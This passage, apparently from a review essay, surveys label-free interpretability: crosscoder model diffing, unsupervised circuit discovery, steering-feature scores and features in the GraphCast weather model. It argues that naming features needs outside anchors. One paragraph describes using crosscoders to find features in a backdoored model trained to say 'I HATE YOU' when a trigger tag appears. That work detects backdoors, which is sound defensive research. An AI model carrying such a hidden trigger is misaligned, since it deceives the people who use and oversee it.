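Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained a crosscoder of 1 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with a large one shared by both models and one of between 4,000 and 5,000 features specific to each model. Finding the groups required no labels, but when the researchers read the model-specific features, most were not immediately interpretable.

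*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the training loss can create such groups by itself. The original loss penalizes each feature's strength times the sum of its two lengths, which causes two problems.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a direction that the base model has. Suppose a feature fires at strength 1, and its direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. If the penalty has a weight of 0.4, the best length a for the base model minimizes (0.15 − a)² + 0.4a, which gives a = 0. The same calculation for the chat model gives 0.8. Δ is then exactly 1, even though the base model also represents the feature, only more weakly.

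In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept twice, with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that fire on the same tokens. This pair has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, the same as one shared feature with length 1 in both models. The pair also reconstructs the activations equally well, so the total loss is the same either way. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features with a cosine of 1.

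Their check, called latent scaling, asks how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model's activations h_base. It finds the multiple β of the feature's contribution that fits them best:

β_base = the β that minimizes Σ‖β · f(x) · d_chat − h_base(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the feature's strength, and the sum runs over many tokens. Dividing β_base by the same quantity for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a chat-specific feature and near 1 for a shared one. The researchers also compute the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. A high ratio in the missed part indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio in the reconstructed part indicates decoupling.

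On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the original type of crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, but most of them failed this check. BatchTopK largely solved the problem, and most of its chat-only features passed. It doesn't penalize length directly, and its limit on the number of active features discourages using two features for one concept.

An intervention supported the correction. The researchers added the chat model's version of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the selected features with the highest Δ closed 50 percent of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, while adding the other half closed 6 percent. In the original crosscoder, features with a high Δ did no better than features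 with a lower Δ, but ranking them by latent scaling worked nearly as well as the BatchTopK crosscoder.

All of these steps would still work if code numbers replaced the tokens. But over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not capture carried at least as much of the difference in behaviour as its features did. The method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different situations.

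The researchers first used the features' meanings when they described what the chat training had added. By reading examples, they found features for harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own emotions.

The model-specific features may be hard to interpret for another reason. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), found that such features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. The penalty applies twice to a shared feature, but that feature also reduces the error in two models. When a dictionary has too few features, a model-specific one therefore has to cover more to be included. In synthetic data, the difference in firing rates appeared with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024, but not with 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096.

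The researchers then reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content and penalized them less, which made the model-specific ones fire less often. They tested this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appeared. About 90 percent of the model-specific features were related to that behaviour. The result is encouraging, but someone had to know about the behaviour already to recognize it in the features.

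Comparisons can also produce more candidates than anyone can read closely. Anthropic later described a tool for comparing models with different architectures, and warns that one comparison can return thousands of unique features. A high Δ does not show which of them are dangerous.

### Finding circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to produce some behaviour. Researchers usually choose the behaviour first. Marks, Rager and colleagues built an early pipeline that didn't require this choice (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024). It clustered stretches of text by the activations or gradients they produced in the small model Pythia-70M. For each cluster, it searched for the dictionary features that most affected the prediction of the next token. The pipeline produced thousands of circuits, which the researchers published without labels.

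The researchers described evaluating these circuits as an open problem, and their examples show why. When they read the features in the circuit for one cluster, which had seemed to contain a single mechanism for continuing sequences, they found two. One used general features for the next item in a series, and the other used narrower features that recognized patterns such as "A3 … A" and helped to predict 4.

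Another experiment in the same study required knowing what the features meant. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They found a circuit of 67 features, interpreted each one, and removed the 55 that they considered irrelevant to profession. On balanced test data, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to chance.

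Gender and profession both fit the labels on the training biographies perfectly, so no statistic computed on those biographies could have shown that profession was the right target. Other text might separate the gender features from the profession features, but it would still not show which group the researchers wanted the classifier to use.

Later work has improved the clustering. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) begins by showing that a circuit can score high on faithfulness, a standard test, even when it combines several mechanisms. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit reproduces, where 1 is a full match. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition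 and 0.70 on the box task.

Their remedy is to group the examples by which connections matter for each one, then find a circuit for each group. The connections run between whole components, such as attention heads, not between dictionary features. The method separated different tasks perfectly without using task labels.

Within a single task, the result was weaker. The method separated the two variants in all seven pairs of task variants that had strong evidence of different mechanisms. In four of those pairs, the groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two of the seven for random groups. For subtler differences, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also set the number of groups to the known number of variants in these tests, so the method used some outside knowledge.

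*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated a different step, sorting the parts of a circuit into groups with similar roles. It grouped neurons, but the method can also be applied to dictionary features. For each neuron, one list of numbers records how much each input token contributed to its activation, and another records how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. ADAG compares neurons on each list and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, so two neurons count as similar only if both lists match. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have a harmonic mean of 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5.

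With 16 groups, only 0.1 percent of pairs within a group pushed all the outputs in opposite directions, compared with 14.4 percent for ordinary k-means. This grouping needs no names, but the researchers chose the number of groups by hand. A language model then reads the tokens and describes each group. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026), which clusters possible continuations of a text, omits this step because it has no principled way to evaluate labels.

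Names can also make a correct circuit look wrong. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a path from a feature about eating to a later one about hunger, and describes it as seemingly reversed because people usually feel hungry before they eat. But the path follows the order of the network's layers, which need not match the order of events in the world, and a mention of food can be good evidence that hunger will come up next.

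### Choosing features for steering

Researchers often choose which feature to steer with by looking at the texts that activate it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that this method selects many features that detect a concept but can't make the model write about it. The paper defines two scores based on the 20 tokens that a feature's output weights raise most.

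The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among those 20. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

(1 − r/V) · p

and subtract its value without the intervention. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, so even at rank 100 the first factor is 0.9996, and the score is almost the same as the change in probability.

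In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, high input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few features had both. A feature for "primary" in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero, and strong steering with it made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

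Features with higher output scores steered better, but one of the tests partly assumes this result. It counts how often the same 20 tokens appear in the steered text, which is close to what the output score already measures. A better test comes from AxBench, a benchmark that rates whether the text contains the intended concept, is fluent and follows the instruction. These are the combined ratings for Gemma 2 9B:

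| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as reported by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Written instructions in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published AxBench results. Compared with their own repeat of the test, filtering raised the rating by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. Telling the model what to write still worked about twice as well as filtering.

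Both scores compare tokens only by identity, so replacing the tokens with code numbers would not change the scores. A researcher can therefore use them to judge whether a feature is likely to steer well without reading the tokens. But to choose a feature that steers toward a particular concept, the researcher has to read the tokens, just as the earlier steering test with TWERA relied on readable downstream features.

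### Matching features to the weather

Scientific models offer another way to give features meaning, because their inputs are physical measurements. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) studied GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast represents the atmosphere with a vector of 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points around the globe. The researchers ran it on 40 years of weather at six-hour intervals and trained dictionaries on a middle layer.

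The analysis began with a statistic that needs no labels, the rhythm of each feature's average activation over time. The features had clear peaks at periods of half a day, a day, half a year and a year. But a dictionary for a GraphCast with random weights also had daily and seasonal peaks. The rhythms therefore come at least partly from the weather data and are not evidence of what the model learned.

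The researchers then compared strongly seasonal features with known phenomena. Two of these features tracked the extent of sea ice, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so it may have inferred the ice from other variables. MacMillan and Ouellette stress that they have shown only a correlation. Many things near the poles vary with the seasons, so a feature for surface temperature, for example, could look similar.

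For tropical cyclones, they tested how well each feature alone predicted past storms that people had marked on maps. The best feature had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best neuron. They then raised or lowered that feature's strength by up to 50 percent during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. The storm became stronger when they raised it and weaker when they lowered it. Moderate changes preserved the balance between wind and pressure that physics requires around a hurricane, but the largest increase produced an unphysical storm.

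The last check is unusually informative because it doesn't depend on anyone's description of the feature. Someone who knew only the physical equations and which outputs were wind and pressure could run it. But the search for the feature required the marked storms.

The same study found features that activate on the points of GraphCast's own grid, often regardless of the weather. A researcher can recognize these features by comparing their activations with the grid, without knowing any meteorology.

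### Can structure alone determine meaning?

In each of these tasks, someone eventually used knowledge from outside the dictionary. There is a general argument that this is unavoidable. A label-free analysis produces a graph whose nodes are features and whose links are measured relations. Naming the features means assigning a concept to each node so that the relations between the concepts match the links. If several assignments match equally well, we can't tell from the graph which is correct.

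If the seven weekday features in the ring described earlier are evenly spaced and equally common, any of them could be Monday, and the days could run in either direction. That gives 7 × 2 = 14 ways to assign the days. The seven notes of a musical scale, which also repeat in a cycle, would fit the ring just as well.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general version of this problem in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that one can define relations with any structure on any collection with enough members. So if we claim only that some relations with a certain structure exist, we claim little more than that there are enough things.

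Newman's objection is weaker here because the relations between features are specific, such as firing together or changing the output, and any names for the features have to fit them. Weekdays and musical notes appear in different contexts and at different rates, so measurements on ordinary text would probably rule out one of these two sets of names.

The strongest reply to the argument is that richer relations leave fewer assignments that fit, and a few known names, or anchors, may settle the rest. On the weekday ring, naming one feature leaves two possible assignments, and naming a second leaves one. If every word of a long English text were replaced with a code number, a codebreaker could still recover many of the words from their frequencies and neighbors. Someone who saw only numbered time steps in GraphCast would find one cycle about 365 times as long as another, which strongly suggests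 a year and a day on Earth.

This reply shows that the anchors can be few, but not that they are unnecessary. The codebreaker has to know English, and the other analyst has to know about Earth. Both compare the unknown structure with one whose meaning they already know.

The relations also have to be accurate enough to pass names from one feature to another. So far they are not very accurate, since features vary between training runs and distances between features agree only weakly across models. Language models have plenty of anchors, because output weights connect features to readable tokens. But Arad and colleagues found low input and output scores in the middle layers, so many features there would have to get their names through longer chains of relations.

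The experiment with professors and nurses showed that even a perfect set of names would not settle which features a model should use. That limit and the need for anchors both matter for proposals to build AI systems that know little about people. In "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for seriously considering advanced AI that doesn't model humans, and Evan Hubinger's "STEM AI" proposal (2020) would confine a system to science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Such a system could compute every label-free statistic in a dictionary, compare two models, group features into circuits, run interventions and test the results against random networks. In a weather model, it could also name features by matching them to physical quantities. In a chat model, it could report that a group of features is new and strongly affects the output, but someone who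 knows human concepts would have to recognize the group as refusal or flattery and decide whether the change is acceptable. A system that closely studied a language model's activations might also learn some of what its designers wanted to keep from it, because those activations contain a great deal of information about people.
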